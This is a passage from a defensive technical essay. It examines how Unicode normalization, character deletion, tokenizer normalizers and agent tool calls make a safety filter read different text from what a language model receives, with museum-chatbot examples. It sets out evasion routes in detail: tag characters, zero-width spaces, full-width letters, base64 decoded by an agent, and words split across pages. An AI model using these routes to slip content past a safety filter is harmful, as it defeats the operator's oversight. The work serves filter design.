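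Deletion can also remove visible text. translit's documentation describes a common cleaning method that applies NFKD and then discards every character outside ASCII. It lists Haystack, a framework for search applications, and Whisper, a speech-recognition system, as software that uses the method. The method reduces "Привет мир", Russian for "Hello world", to a single space. A document reduced this way can't be found in a search index. A filter that received text cleaned this way would get the same input, two spaces and a question mark, for both "Когда вы открываетесь?" ("When do you open?") and "Как полировать серебро?" ("How do I polish silver?").

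Truncation deletes the end of a text, so the Sentra-Guard classifier that reads 64 tokens must give the same score to any two prompts whose translations begin with the same 64 tokens. Removing markup can have a similar effect. In Chennabasappa and colleagues' travel example, the hostile instruction is in an HTML comment on a review site. If a converter removed comments from the filter's copy but not from the agent's, the instruction would never reach Prompt Guard.

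Still, deletion can help a filter, for instance by removing a zero-width space that splits "polish". The step is safe if the deleted characters carry no meaning for the model, and the operator can't assume this for every invisible character. The filter path could replace tag characters with a visible marker, so that the filter at least has evidence that something was there. But the marker would not reveal what the characters spell, and it would also appear in harmless messages with an English flag emoji. (Deletion can also join the remaining characters into a new string, and some operators scan the raw text as well; later sections cover both.)

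### Evidence from detecting AI-written text

The DeBERTa-ConPara experiment measured in detail how normalization can affect a classifier. Mady and colleagues tested their detector on the four combinations of raw and normalized text described earlier, each with and without handcrafted statistics about the writing. The statistics lowered detection in every combination. The test set had 672,000 passages, and the benchmark's organizers kept the labels hidden.

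Normalizing the passages at classification time raised detection in all four comparisons. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the average gain was 13.45 percentage points for detectors trained on normalized text and 1.94 points for those trained on raw text. Almost all of the gains came from passages with look-alike letters and passages with zero-width spaces, two of the twelve test categories.

| Training text | Text to classify | Caught with look-alike letters | Caught with zero-width spaces |
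|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Raw | Raw | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.98% | 96.98% |

Most of the improvement came from training on raw text, which included altered passages, and normalization at classification time closed the remaining gap. For the detector trained on raw text, normalization slightly reduced detection of unaltered passages, from 97.17% to 96.98%. If the two kinds of alteration were equally common, the gain would outweigh this loss once about 1% of AI-written passages contained one of them.

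Normalizing the training data harmed the detector by removing its altered examples, but the size of the harm is less certain. Mady and colleagues trained each configuration once, and in a separate check, three runs of one configuration with different random seeds differed by up to 10.68 points. The drop of 14.3 points on raw passages exceeds that range. The drops on normalized passages, 2.05 points without the handcrafted statistics and 7.27 with them, fall within it and are weaker evidence of harm.

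Some of this probably carries over to safety filters. Look-alike letters make a tokenizer break familiar words into unusual pieces, which is a problem for safety classifiers too. Prompt Guard 2 belongs to the same DeBERTa family as this detector. Mady and colleagues also found the pattern in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector with a different tokenizer and no trained classifier. With normalization, the probability that it ranked an AI-written passage above a human-written one rose from 0.683 to 0.873 for look-alike letters and from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width spaces. However, all the test passages were in English, and replacing look-alike letters can damage text in other scripts, as it did with "Москва".

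The advice to train on raw text applies here only if the training set contains altered prompts. Otherwise, the developer would have to add some to benefit.

The experiment can't show how much collisions harm a safety filter. A passage's label depends on who wrote it, and inserting invisible characters does not change the author. An altered passage and its clean copy therefore have the same label, so merging them satisfies the condition for a perfect filter. A safety filter's correct verdict depends on what the target model receives, including any invisible text. Mady and colleagues' normalizer deletes every Unicode format character, including the tag characters. If only the filter used this normalizer and the model received raw text, it would cause the deletion problem described above. A test like theirs would still show an improvement, because none of the deleted characters affects the label.

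## When the model reads text the filter never saw

A differential can also arise in the opposite order, when the filter checks the raw text and a later step rewrites it for the target model. Then f(x) = x, but m(x) is the rewritten text. The museum's question about polishing silver, written in full-width characters, got past the filter in much the same way.

A filter that reads raw text has lost no information, unlike one that receives only normalized text. As long as m always gives the same output for the same input, the raw text x determines what the model will receive, so a perfect filter could work out m(x) and judge that. To do so, it would have to recognize every raw text that m turns into a forbidden one. If m replaces full-width letters with ordinary ones, lower-case "polish" can be written in 2^6 = 64 ways, since each of the six letters can take either form. If m deletes even one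 kind of invisible character, there are infinitely many ways, so a word list can't hold them all. A search pattern could allow for that character at every position, but the operator would have to revise the pattern whenever the model path changed.

### Validating before canonicalizing

MITRE lists the general form of this mistake as CWE-180, "Validate Before Canonicalize". Canonicalizing an input means converting it to a single standard form. If a program checks the input before converting it, the check misses anything that becomes unacceptable only through the conversion.

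MITRE's example of CWE-180 is a program that should open files in only one folder. It checks that the requested path begins with the folder's name, then resolves the path to its standard form. Since two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", a path can begin with the right name and still lead outside the folder. The corrected program resolves the path first and checks the result. Another listed product searched web addresses for characters such as "<" before decoding the addresses, so encoded versions of those characters passed. MITRE puts CWE-180 in the same family as CWE-181, where the check comes before a step that removes unwanted data.

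The order matters for a prompt containing "café". Suppose the museum's list of food and drink words contains "café" with "é" as one code point. A visitor pastes in a question from a document that stores the letter as "e" plus a combining accent, and the target model's tokenizer applies NFC.

| Stage | Wrong order | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Text arrives | c, a, f, e, U+0301 | c, a, f, e, U+0301 |
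| First step | The filter looks for c, a, f, U+00E9, finds nothing and passes the question | NFC combines the last two code points, giving c, a, f, U+00E9 |
| Second step | NFC combines the last two code points, giving c, a, f, U+00E9 | The filter finds the word and blocks the question |
| Model receives | The forbidden word, exactly as it appears on the list | Nothing |

Turning off NFC in the tokenizer would remove the differential, but the filter would still pass the question and the model would probably still understand it, because many language models can read "café" in either spelling. Moving NFC in front of the filter works because it converts the word to the spelling on the filter's list.

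MITRE advises developers to decode and canonicalize input to the application's "current internal representation" before validating it, and to make sure that the application doesn't decode the same input twice. In web addresses, "%25" stands for the percent sign, so one round of decoding turns "caf%25C3%25A9" into "caf%C3%A9" and a second turns that into "café". If the application decodes once before the filter and another component decodes again afterwards, the filter reads "caf%C3%A9" instead of "café". NFC doesn't have this problem, because applying it a second time doesn't change the text.

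Rewriting text after the filter has scanned it can also cause false blocks. If a web page mentions the café only in an HTML comment, and a converter would later strip that comment, the filter blocks the page even though its converted text would have been acceptable.

### Normalizers inside tokenizers

Operators can easily overlook the late step when nobody on their team wrote it. A model usually comes with a tokenizer, whose configuration can include a normalizer. Hugging Face's *Components*, part of the documentation for a widely used tokenizer library, describes the normalizer as an optional component that processes the string before the tokenizer splits it. Options include the four Unicode normalization forms, lower-casing, accent removal and custom replacements, and a developer can chain several together. The pre-tokenizer then makes the first rough split and may also modify the string.

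Altıntaş and colleagues documented these settings for the fourteen tokenizers in their study. Ten apply no Unicode normalization, two apply NFC, one applies NFD and one applies NFKC. The last two columns of the table follow from the definitions of the normalization forms.

| Tokenizer | Unicode normalization | "café" with a separate accent | "ｐｏｌｉｓｈ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Phi-3, Tekken | None | Keeps five code points | Stays full-width |
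| Qwen 3, Aya | NFC | Becomes four code points | Stays full-width |
| XGLM | NFKC | Becomes four code points | Becomes "polish" |

If the museum replaced Llama 3.2 with Qwen 3, its model path would gain an NFC step without any change to the museum's own code, and the filter's old test results would no longer apply to the deployment. The table covers only these versions, and developers can change the settings in the next release, so an operator has to check the configuration of the exact model in use. An operator using a closed model over the internet may have no configuration file to check.

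A tokenizer with no Unicode normalization can still change text. The tokenizer for mBERT, a multilingual model from Google, is one of the ten without Unicode normalization, but it collapses whitespace and replaces or removes zero-width characters. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes a component that reproduces the original BERT model's text preparation. By default, the component removes control characters, converts every kind of whitespace to an ordinary space and lower-cases the text.

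### Inference engines that apply the step or skip it

A configuration file has an effect only if the inference engine, the software that runs the model, follows it. llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on a laptop or a company's own hardware, has a separate routine for each type of tokenizer. In a copy of the source code hosted by Hex, a package registry, the routine for byte-pair encoding splits the text without normalizing Unicode first. The routine for unigram tokenizers does normalize first. The routine for WordPiece, the type that BERT uses, applies NFD normalization, drops control characters and lower-cases everything.

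Qwen 3 uses byte-pair encoding, and its configuration specifies NFC. In software that follows the configuration, the visitor's "café" reaches the model as four code points. In llama.cpp it arrives as five, unless some other part of the engine normalizes the text before calling the routine. A developer who tests the filter with one engine and deploys the model with another can therefore test with different text from what the deployed model receives. llama.cpp also changes often, so its behavior may depend on the version.

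Some engine developers take care over this. *SentencePieceNormalizationStep.cs*, a file in Microsoft's tokenizer library for .NET, runs the configured normalizers first to match Hugging Face's order. The fast tokenizer documented in docs.rs' *fastokens 0.2.0* supports NFC and returns an error if a configuration specifies a normalizer it doesn't have. An error is inconvenient but better than silently skipping the step, because the operator learns about the mismatch before any visitor finds it.

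The llama.cpp project has a script, *test-tokenizer-random*, that sends the same text, much of it random, through llama.cpp and Hugging Face's software and reports where the tokens differ. The script also includes edge cases that the developers found while debugging, such as "¼", the letter "å" and non-breaking spaces. Different tokens don't prove that the strings differed, since two engines can split the same string differently, but an operator could use this method to find prompts worth examining.

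A port to another programming language can also tokenize text differently. In a GitHub issue, a user reported that a Swift program produced different tokens for a Qwen model than a Python program did, and suspected that the Swift version had used a generic tokenizer instead of Qwen's.

### Document converters and prompt templates

Document converters rewrite text more visibly, but a different team may run them. In HTML, an author can write "café" as "caf&eacute;". If the filter scans the page's source and the model receives the converted page, only the model gets the "é". PDF converters often rejoin words that a line break has split, so "pol-" at the end of one line and "ish" at the start of the next become "polish". A filter that scans the text before this step misses the word.

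Prompt templates mostly add text, which isn't part of m(x) by the definition above. However, template code may also trim the user's message or replace characters in it, and some tokenizers convert certain strings in a message into control tokens. Even small differences in spacing can change the tokens. Hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* compares how Hugging Face's template and Axolotl, a tool for fine-tuning models, prepare the same conversation. Axolotl put an extra space after the opening marker, and the tokens that followed were different.

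Bug fixes can also change the model's preprocessing. As Willison noted in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Microsoft released its Phi-4 model with one bug in the tokenizer definition and another in the chat template. The developers Daniel and Michael Han published corrected files. An operator should rerun the filter's tests after installing a fix like this, even though the model's weights and the filter haven't changed.

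### A measured case in email

Email filters face the same problem, but with a person reading the text instead of a model. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a large phishing campaign that Microsoft recorded in its email-security service. The senders put invisible tag characters inside finance-related words. A recipient would see each word whole, but a filter that compared the raw text with a word list would not find it.

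Microsoft's researchers found the campaign by accident. They had written a search rule for tag characters to find emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The rule also matched the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales until the researchers excluded them. Microsoft (2026) reports that the rule matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages the researchers sampled contained no instructions to an AI system.

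In the first phase, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages per weekday, peaking on 26 February, and almost none at weekends. By late March, the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and the high-volume phase ended after 15 May. Senders with finance-themed domain names accounted for roughly 96% of what the rule matched. The wider campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they largely stopped using them.

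These figures measure how often the senders tried the technique. How often it worked is much less clear. Microsoft says that layers that didn't depend on detecting tag characters, including sender and link reputation and trained classifiers, flagged over 99% of the messages. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word 'funding' in spam* concluded that the campaign had failed. That is reasonable for Microsoft's customers, but the data don't cover other mail services, and Microsoft doesn't report how a word filter would have done by itself. Its researchers point out that the result depends on whether a filter normalizes the text first.

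The senders relayed their mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform. A company spokesperson told Microsoft that it had tested the technique, and that its moderation systems gave messages with invisible characters the same verdicts as plain versions and treated heavy use of such characters as suspicious. If so, the characters didn't affect the verdicts, but matching verdicts don't mean the messages were blocked, and the platform did relay this campaign.

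Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match", which means removing or replacing invisible characters before searching for suspicious words. Its service can also take a picture of a message and extract the text from it. This is an attempt to give the filter m(x), since the picture shows what the recipient will see.

### What carries over to language models

The study is good evidence that people will exploit this kind of mismatch on a large scale when doing so takes little effort. The same mechanism works against a language model if something on the model path deletes the invisible characters after the filter has read the text. The target model then receives the whole word, as the recipient does in the study.

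A mail program hides tag characters from its reader, but a language model may receive them as tokens if nothing deletes them first. The filter and the model then have the same string, so there is no preprocessing differential, and whether the filter misses the text depends on which of them better handles a word broken up by tag characters.

An email operator can strip invisible characters from the filter's copy alone, because the recipient will never see them. If a chatbot operator did that, the model could still receive a hidden sentence that the filter's copy lacked, which is the deletion problem from the previous section. Microsoft separately recommends applying the same normalization before an AI assistant receives the email. This step is essential for a language model, because stripping only the filter's copy is unsafe.

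The 99% figure probably doesn't carry over either. An email arrives with a sender, a network address and links, all of which may have a reputation. A chatbot's operator may know something about the user's account, but a prompt filter often has only the text.

### Filtering after the last rewriting step

In all these cases, the filter ran too early. It should run after the last step that rewrites text for the model. If the filter receives m(x) and nothing in its own path changes the text further, then f(x) = m(x), and any remaining errors come from the classifier.

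The last step is often the tokenizer's normalizer, which runs inside the inference engine, where a filter can't easily go. There are three ways around this:

- The operator can run the normalizer separately and give its output to the filter. Hugging Face documents a function that does this for a single string.
- The operator can let the target model's tokenizer process the prompt, then decode the tokens back into text for the filter. This captures what the engine really did, though decoding may alter spaces, and it can't recover characters that the tokenizer replaced with an "unknown" token.
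- If the late step is idempotent, the operator can apply the same step before the filter and leave the later one in place. For instance, with NFC in front of the filter, the tokenizer's own NFC has nothing left to change, provided that no other step alters the text in between.

The third method works only if the normalization before the filter matches the normalization in the model's tokenizer. If the first is NFC and the second is NFKC, the filter sees "ｐｏｌｉｓｈ" in full-width letters and the model still sees "polish". The operator also has to check the filter's own tokenizer for steps such as lower-casing, which would bring the differential back.

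Only someone who controls or can reproduce the last step can follow the rule completely. A company that uses a closed model over the internet can filter the text it sends, but the provider may rewrite that text before the model receives it. The provider would then have to run the final check or publish exactly what its software does to a prompt.

### Agents have no last step

The rule assumes that the model receives a prompt once and then answers. An agent instead calls tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and uses their output to decide what to do next. Every call can add new text to the context, which is the full text that the model works from.

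Suppose the museum has an agent that sorts visitors' comments, and one comment contains "Y2Fmw6k=", which is "café" in base64. The filter passes the comment. The agent then recognizes the encoding and calls a decoding tool, which returns "café". The operator had placed the filter after every rewriting step that existed when the comment arrived, but the agent added another during its run, and this put the forbidden word in the model's context.

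The operator can adapt the rule by checking each piece of text when it enters the context, including every tool's output. The filter then receives "café" from the decoding tool and can block it. LlamaFirewall scans web pages this way.

The extra checks take time. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and each returns 2,000 tokens, Prompt Guard 2 must scan four segments per call, or 200 in total. At Meta's reported speeds, the larger model would take about 18 seconds to scan them one after another, and the smaller one about 4 seconds. That may be acceptable in a task that lasts several minutes, and scanning segments in parallel would shorten the wait.

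Checking each piece separately can miss content spread over several pieces. An agent might read a long document one page at a time, with "how to pol-" at the bottom of one page and "ish silver" at the top of the next. Neither page contains the forbidden word, but the model receives both halves and can join them. To catch this, the filter could rescan the whole context after every call. In the example with 50 calls, the total would rise from 200 segments to 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 5,100, which would take the larger model almost eight minutes. Rescanning only the newest text and a little of the preceding text would take much less compute and still catch the split word, but it would miss pieces that are far apart.

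With stored memories, the delay between when the filter checks a text and when the model reads it is longer. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example in which a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and weeks later the assistant's advice on a major purchase is biased. If an assistant saves a summary of what it has read, a check on the original text doesn't cover that summary. The operator would need to filter the summary when the assistant saves or loads it.

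Some decoding leaves no text for a filter to check. A model may work out what "Y2Fmw6k=" means without calling a tool, which is a difference in ability rather than a preprocessing differential. An agent may also pass the encoded string to another program that decodes it and uses the result, for example in an email. The decoded word then never enters the model's context, so the operator has to check the email before the program sends it.

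## When normalization creates the harmful string

In most of the museum's examples, the visitor's question contained the forbidden word, but in capitals, full-width letters or some other spelling. A normalizer can also produce a forbidden word that nobody typed. This happens most easily when it deletes a character, because that joins the text on either side.

### A gateway that looks for "delete"

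The standard illustration comes from *Proposed Update Unicode Technical Report #36* (Davis and Suignard, 2014), a version of the Unicode Consortium's guide to security problems in Unicode text. In it, a gateway checks incoming text for the word "delete". The gateway receives "deXlete", where X stands for a noncharacter, one of 66 code points that Unicode will never assign to a character. It doesn't find "delete" and lets the string through, which is reasonable because "deXlete" may be harmless as it stands. An internal process later silently removes the X, and the system now contains the word the gateway was supposed to block.

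The process that dropped the X may have complied with the Unicode standard, since some versions before 5.2 allowed developers to claim that a program preserved the interpretation of text even if it deleted noncharacters. Davis and Suignard warn that any invisible deletion may cause a security problem and advise replacing the characters instead.

They also describe a "cardinal" security rule that forbids a conversion from creating a character where no valid character existed before. That rule would not have prevented "delete" from forming, because dropping the X adds no new character. A step can create a word just by bringing existing characters next to each other.

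Nobody has maintained Technical Report 36 since 2014, and there are no plans for another version, according to the Unicode Consortium's status notice, *Stabilized Technical Report*. The Consortium warns that some of the report's recommendations may conflict with newer standards or mislead readers. One newer standard is *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, the source of the skeleton procedure for look-alike letters. *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* shows that this standard was still under revision for Unicode 17.0. An operator should therefore check the old report's specific advice against its successors. The "deXlete" example applies to every version of the standard, because dropping the X always leaves "delete".

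### Collapse into an unsafe value

MITRE's *CWE-182*, "Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value", is the general form of this weakness and belongs to the same catalogue as CWE-180. It covers products that filter data in a way that reduces it to something unsafe. Of the six observed examples MITRE lists, five involve file paths, one involves scripts in web pages, and none involves a language model.

In at least two of the examples, the step that removed text was a security measure that could produce the kind of text it was supposed to remove. One product used a search pattern to keep users out of folders they weren't allowed to open, and another stripped script tags to protect people viewing a page.

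The "deXlete" case fits CWE-182, which MITRE links to a Java coding rule called "Eliminate noncharacter code points before validation". It also fits CWE-180, which concerns checking a text before converting it. The two entries suggest different repairs. The developer can move the gateway after the process that drops the X, or make that process replace the X with something visible. Moving the gateway is more general because it also covers changes that don't delete anything.

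### Revealing a meaning and creating one

Davis and Suignard's gateway protects software that reacts to an exact string. A program that runs a command called "delete" does nothing with "deXlete". But most people would read "deXlete" as a typing error for "delete", and a capable language model probably would too. The string would then be dangerous even before anything removed the X.

A normalizer reveals a forbidden meaning if the target model could already read it in the raw text, and creates it if the model can read it only in the normalized text. The Unicode Consortium's 2010 draft of the report gives two further examples, where a later step turns "DELETE" in capitals, or the same word in circled letters, into plain "delete". If the target is a language model, this step clearly reveals the meaning in the case of the capitals, and probably also in the case of the circled letters. Conversion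 to an older character set can have the same effect, because many converters replace a character missing from that set with the nearest one available.

To tell whether the normalizer revealed a forbidden meaning or created it, a tester can switch off normalization on the model path, including any built into the tokenizer, and ask the target model to restate the user's question. The tester then repeats the request with the normalized text. The normalizer revealed the meaning if it appears in both restatements, and created it if it appears only in the second. Asking for a restatement works better than asking for an answer, because a model trained to avoid the subject might refuse to answer both times.

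Suppose the museum keeps borrowed paintings in Room 12, and its filter blocks questions about that room. The online map labels another room "Room 1²", where the small 2 refers to a footnote about opening hours. A visitor copies the label into a question, and NFKC changes it to "Room 12". The table shows the restatements to expect from a model that can read full-width letters and superscripts.

| Raw text | After NFKC | Restatement of raw text | Restatement of normalized text | What NFKC did |
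|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I ｐｏｌｉｓｈ silver? | How do I polish silver? | How to polish silver | How to polish silver | Revealed the meaning |
| Is Room 1² open? | Is Room 12 open? | Whether Room 1 is open | Whether Room 12 is open | Created the meaning |

If the filter runs before NFKC, it passes the question about Room 1, and the model then answers a question about Room 12. If the filter runs after NFKC, it blocks a visitor's permitted question. The definition used so far counts this block as correct, because J is applied to the text the model would receive, which is a question about Room 12. A tester who compares only V(m(x)) with J(m(x)) would therefore record a correct verdict. To find such cases, the tester also has to compare J(x) with J(m(x)).

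Forbidden strings can also form on the filter path alone. Suppose preprocessing removes all spaces from the filter's copy so that the filter can catch words written with spaces between their letters. The question "Why is the ticket info odd?" becomes "Whyistheticketinfoodd?", which contains "food". A filter that searches for that word blocks the question, although the model would have received it with its spaces. This is an ordinary false block, and the substitution test would trace it to preprocessing.

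The two problems need different repairs. When a normalizer creates a meaning, the operator can remove the danger by changing or dropping the normalizer. Switching off a normalizer that only reveals a meaning doesn't make the deployment safer, because the model can still answer the full-width question about polishing. In that case, the operator has to improve what the filter can recognize.

The test result depends on the model. If a tokenizer replaces every full-width letter with an "unknown" token, the model can't read "ｐｏｌｉｓｈ" in the raw text, and for that model NFKC creates the meaning. Many results will fall between the two labels. If a model restates the raw text as a question about polishing in 4 of 20 attempts, and the normalized text in all 20, the normalizer has raised the rate from 20% to 100%. The tester should report both rates rather than choose a label.

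### Why one pass may not be enough

Deleting a string can also recreate it. Suppose a converter removes the footnote numbers from a catalogue page but leaves their empty brackets, so a developer adds a step that deletes "()". If the page had one pair of brackets inside another, the step receives "(())", deletes the inner pair, and outputs the outer pair, "()". Similarly, deleting "tea" from "tteaea" leaves "tea".

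Most search-and-replace functions scan a text once, from left to right, and don't recheck places where they have joined pieces of text. A second pass would find the new pair of brackets.

A step that deletes only single characters on a fixed list can't cause this problem. No character left after the first pass is on the list, so a second pass has nothing to remove. Deleting a forbidden item can join the text on either side into another copy of it only if the item is at least two characters long.

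AWS found the problem in a Java function that people often recommend online for removing tag characters. The function goes through the text only once, and AWS showed that it can create a new tag character in the process. Java stores text in 16-bit units, and each tag character takes up two of them, so deleting one tag character can join the units on either side into another, as with the brackets. AWS's Python version needs only one pass because Python handles text as whole code points.

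The corrected Java function repeats the deletion until the output is the same as the input. It also deletes unpaired units, which are halves of characters without their other half. Deleting the unpaired units would have been enough for this function, although AWS presents the repetition as essential. Once they are gone, only whole characters remain, and putting whole characters side by side never produces a new one. The repetition adds little work and is still a reasonable precaution in case somebody later adds a rule that deletes longer sequences.

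AWS has a second reason for deleting the unpaired units. It reports that many models can reconstruct a tag character from two adjacent halves, even where the programming language keeps them separate. For such a model, joining the halves would only reveal a character it could already read.

AWS doesn't mention that the Java code also deletes some legitimate characters, including most of those in SignWriting, a notation for sign languages. This happens because the code's test for unpaired units uses only the last 16 bits of each code point. An operator who copies the function should correct this test first.

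Repeated deletion always ends. Each pass that changes the text removes at least one character, so a text of n characters can go through at most n such passes, plus one more to confirm that nothing changes. If the step deletes a sequence of L characters, the limit on passes that change the text falls to n/L. For example, if each pass deletes empty pairs of brackets, five nested pairs (ten characters) take five passes to remove and a sixth to confirm.

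The function can be slow in the worst case. For 10,000 characters of nested brackets, it makes 5,000 passes and reads about 25 million characters, which takes a fraction of a second. For a million characters, it reads about 250 billion, which could take minutes. A developer can avoid this by building the output one character at a time and deleting "()" as soon as the output ends with it. The next character is then added right after the earlier text, so the function finds newly formed pairs without starting again.

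The proof covers only steps that shorten the text. Suppose one developer adds a rule that changes "color" to "colour" for a British spelling checker, and another adds a rule that changes it back for a search index. If the application runs one rule per pass and alternates between them, the text will never stabilize. Normalization can also lengthen text, and Davis and Suignard report that NFKC can turn one rare character into 18. NFKC's definition guarantees that its output is stable after one application, but a pipeline that mixes several kinds of step has no such guarantee. The developer should set a maximum number of passes and reject any text that is still changing on the last one.

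### Idempotence

A step that deletes "()" in a single pass isn't idempotent, since a second pass can change its output. Repeating the step until the text stops changing makes it idempotent. This matters for filters because components often apply the same step a different number of times. If the application cleans "(())" once before the filter, and the inference engine cleans it again before the model, the filter receives "()" and the model receives nothing.

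The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* cites a case at Spotify where incorrect handling of idempotence allowed a security breach involving user names with certain characters. The case also involved the risk that two components may use different versions of a Unicode library.

The four Unicode normalization forms are idempotent, but the Unicode Consortium notes in its annex on normalization that some programs written before Unicode 4.1 were not, because they followed a defective specification exactly. The affected sequences don't occur in meaningful text, but someone could write them deliberately to cause trouble, so an operator with very old software has a reason to test it.

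According to the annex, any chain of these four forms is equivalent to a single form, which uses the compatibility mappings if any step in the chain does, and recombines letters and accents if the last step does. An operator can therefore apply NFKC before the filter even if the model's tokenizer applies NFC, because NFC doesn't change text that is already in NFKC. But if the tokenizer applies NFD, it will split "é" into two code points after the filter has processed it as one.

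Differences between versions are harder to rule out. A library can't correctly normalize characters that Unicode added after the library's release, so an old filter and a new model may turn the same new character into different text. The Unicode Consortium defines a stricter process that stops with an error at any character not in the software's Unicode version. Text that passes without an error normalizes the same way under every later version.

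A tester can check whether a complete pipeline is idempotent by running it on a large sample of real and deliberately odd text, running it again on the output, and comparing the two outputs. Any difference proves that it isn't. Finding no differences is good evidence that the pipeline is idempotent on common text, but doesn't prove it for text outside the sample.

### The order of the steps

A pipeline can fail to be idempotent even when each of its steps is. One example is a pipeline that applies case folding, which converts letters to a form without capitals, and then NFKC. Case folding doesn't change "ℍ", a decorative capital H that mathematicians use, because Unicode gives it no lowercase counterpart. NFKC then turns it into an ordinary "H", which a second pass would turn into "h".

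Suppose "honey" is on the museum's list of food words, and a visitor pastes in "ℍoney" from a poster.

| Order of steps | After the first step | After the second step | Does the filter find "honey"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case folding, then NFKC | ℍoney | Honey | No |
| NFKC, then case folding | Honey | honey | Yes |

If the application runs case folding and then NFKC, and later runs both again, the first round leaves "Honey" and the second turns it into "honey". The combination isn't idempotent, even though each step is. The Unicode Consortium's 2010 draft recommends both steps for comparing identifiers and lists NFKC first, which works here.

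NFKC may also have to run again at the end. Unicode's full case folding splits a few letters, such as "ǰ", into a letter and a separate accent, so its output may no longer be in NFKC.

The order also matters when one of the steps deletes characters. Suppose a zero-width space sits between the "e" and the combining accent in "café". The space prevents NFC from combining the two. If the application runs NFC first and then deletes the space, the word ends up as five code points, and a filter that searches for the four-code-point spelling misses it. If the application deletes the space first, NFC combines the "e" and the accent.

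### Joining normalized strings

The same example shows why a text can stop being normalized after a deletion. According to the Unicode Consortium, any substring of a normalized string is also normalized. But deleting from the middle of a string joins the substrings on either side, and the result may not be normalized.

In many prompt templates, a line break or a marker comes directly before the user's message, so an accent at the start of the message has no letter to combine with. The risk is greater when an application cuts a long document into segments, normalizes each one and rejoins them. If a cut falls between the "e" and the accent in "café", each segment is in NFC, but the rejoined document isn't.

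The Consortium describes a way to repair this without normalizing the whole prompt again. The application processes only the characters around the join, out to the nearest character on each side that the normalization can't affect.

Joining fields can create a forbidden meaning without any unusual characters. Suppose a museum's booking form has separate fields for room and time. A visitor enters "Room 1" and "2 p.m.", and the template joins them without a space. The filter checked each field and found nothing, but the model receives "Room 12 p.m."

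A filter that reads the filled template would catch this, but it would also read the operator's instructions. If these include "Do not explain how to polish antiques", a filter that searches for "polish" will block every question. The filter should therefore read only the visitor's fields, joined as they are in the template. Here, adding a space or a label between the fields would also prevent the problem.

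### Comparing the remedies

An operator can replace characters instead of deleting them, reject the text, repeat the step until nothing changes, or run the filter last. The table shows how each remedy alone handles three of the examples. The first two involve deletion, and the third involves NFKC.

| Remedy | deXlete | (()) | Is Room 1² open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace deleted text with "�" | Becomes "de�lete" | Becomes "(�)" | Becomes "Is Room 12 open?" |
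| Reject text that the step would change | Visitor gets an error | Visitor gets an error | Visitor gets an error |
| Repeat until nothing changes | Becomes "delete" | Becomes empty | Becomes "Is Room 12 open?" |
| Run the filter last | Filter blocks "delete" | Filter reads "()" | Filter blocks the question |

Replacing a character instead of deleting it keeps the characters on either side apart, so they can't join to form a word. For text that software can't convert, Davis and Suignard recommend U+FFFD, the "�" that many programs show in place of a damaged character. In Python, a developer can follow this advice by decoding bytes with the "replace" option instead of "ignore", which deletes whatever it can't decode.

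Replacing an invisible character with an ordinary space can create a new word. If a visitor pastes in "Birmingham" with a zero-width space before the last three letters, the text becomes "Birming ham", and a food filter that splits text at spaces would find "ham". Replacing the character with "�" would avoid this. However, a model may well read "de�lete" as "delete", so replacement gives little protection when the meaning was already readable. It also visibly damages text that needs invisible characters, such as Persian.

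Rejecting input avoids the problem because no rewritten text reaches the model. For CWE-182, MITRE advises accepting only input that strictly conforms to a specification, and rejecting or converting the rest. Ordinary language has no such specification, but an operator can reject a narrow class of characters. For example, denied topics in AWS's Bedrock Guardrails can block prompts that contain tag characters, though they don't pass on a cleaned version. AWS advises operators to test denied topics for false alarms on expected traffic. The Scottish flag emoji could cause one because it contains tag characters.

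Repeating a deletion until the text stops changing guarantees only that the deleted item is gone. Removing the X from "deXlete" leaves the forbidden word "delete", and another pass doesn't change it. AWS's loop can therefore ensure that no tag characters remain and still leave unacceptable text.

Of the four options, only running the filter last checks the text the model will receive, whichever step produced it. It works best with replacement or repetition, which make the text predictable before the filter runs.

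The weak point is that someone may later add another step after the filter. The Unicode Consortium describes a system in which components mark the text they have normalized, and other components normalize any unmarked text they receive. Developers can treat filter verdicts the same way. The filter marks text that passes, every function that changes the text removes the mark, and the inference engine accepts only marked text. If a new step deletes an X after the check, the application has to run the filter again before the model can receive the result.

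None of these measures helps the visitor who asked about Room 1. Replacement and repetition still produce a question about Room 12, and rejection or a final filter leaves the visitor without an answer. The operator has to keep the superscript from becoming an ordinary digit, either by normalizing with NFC, which leaves superscripts alone, or by marking them another way before NFKC runs.

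## The argument for giving both components the same normalized text

If an operator normalizes only the filter's copy of a prompt, a harmful prompt and a harmless one can become identical, and no classifier can then judge both correctly. The filter's verdict can also apply to text the model never reads, which happens when software rewrites only the model's copy. Normalizing the prompt once and giving the result to both components avoids both problems.

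### The four premises

The case for this design has four premises:

1. A verdict is evidence only about the text the filter read.
2. One normalizer at the boundary, where text enters the deployment, can feed both components.
3. Nothing after the boundary changes the text.
4. The normalized text is an acceptable substitute for what the user wrote.

If all four hold, the filter and the target model should both receive the normalized text. If N is the shared normalizer, then f(x) = m(x) = N(x) for every prompt x, so there is no preprocessing differential, and any remaining miss or false block comes from the classifier.

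These premises don't explain why the shared text should be normalized, since an operator who sent the raw text to both components would also have f(x) = m(x). One separate reason to normalize is that it can help a classifier, as it did in Mady and colleagues' experiment. Another is that deleting invisible characters removes hidden instructions before the model can act on them. And if the model's tokenizer applies a normalizer, the model won't receive the raw text unchanged even if the operator sends it.

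### Collisions under a shared normalizer

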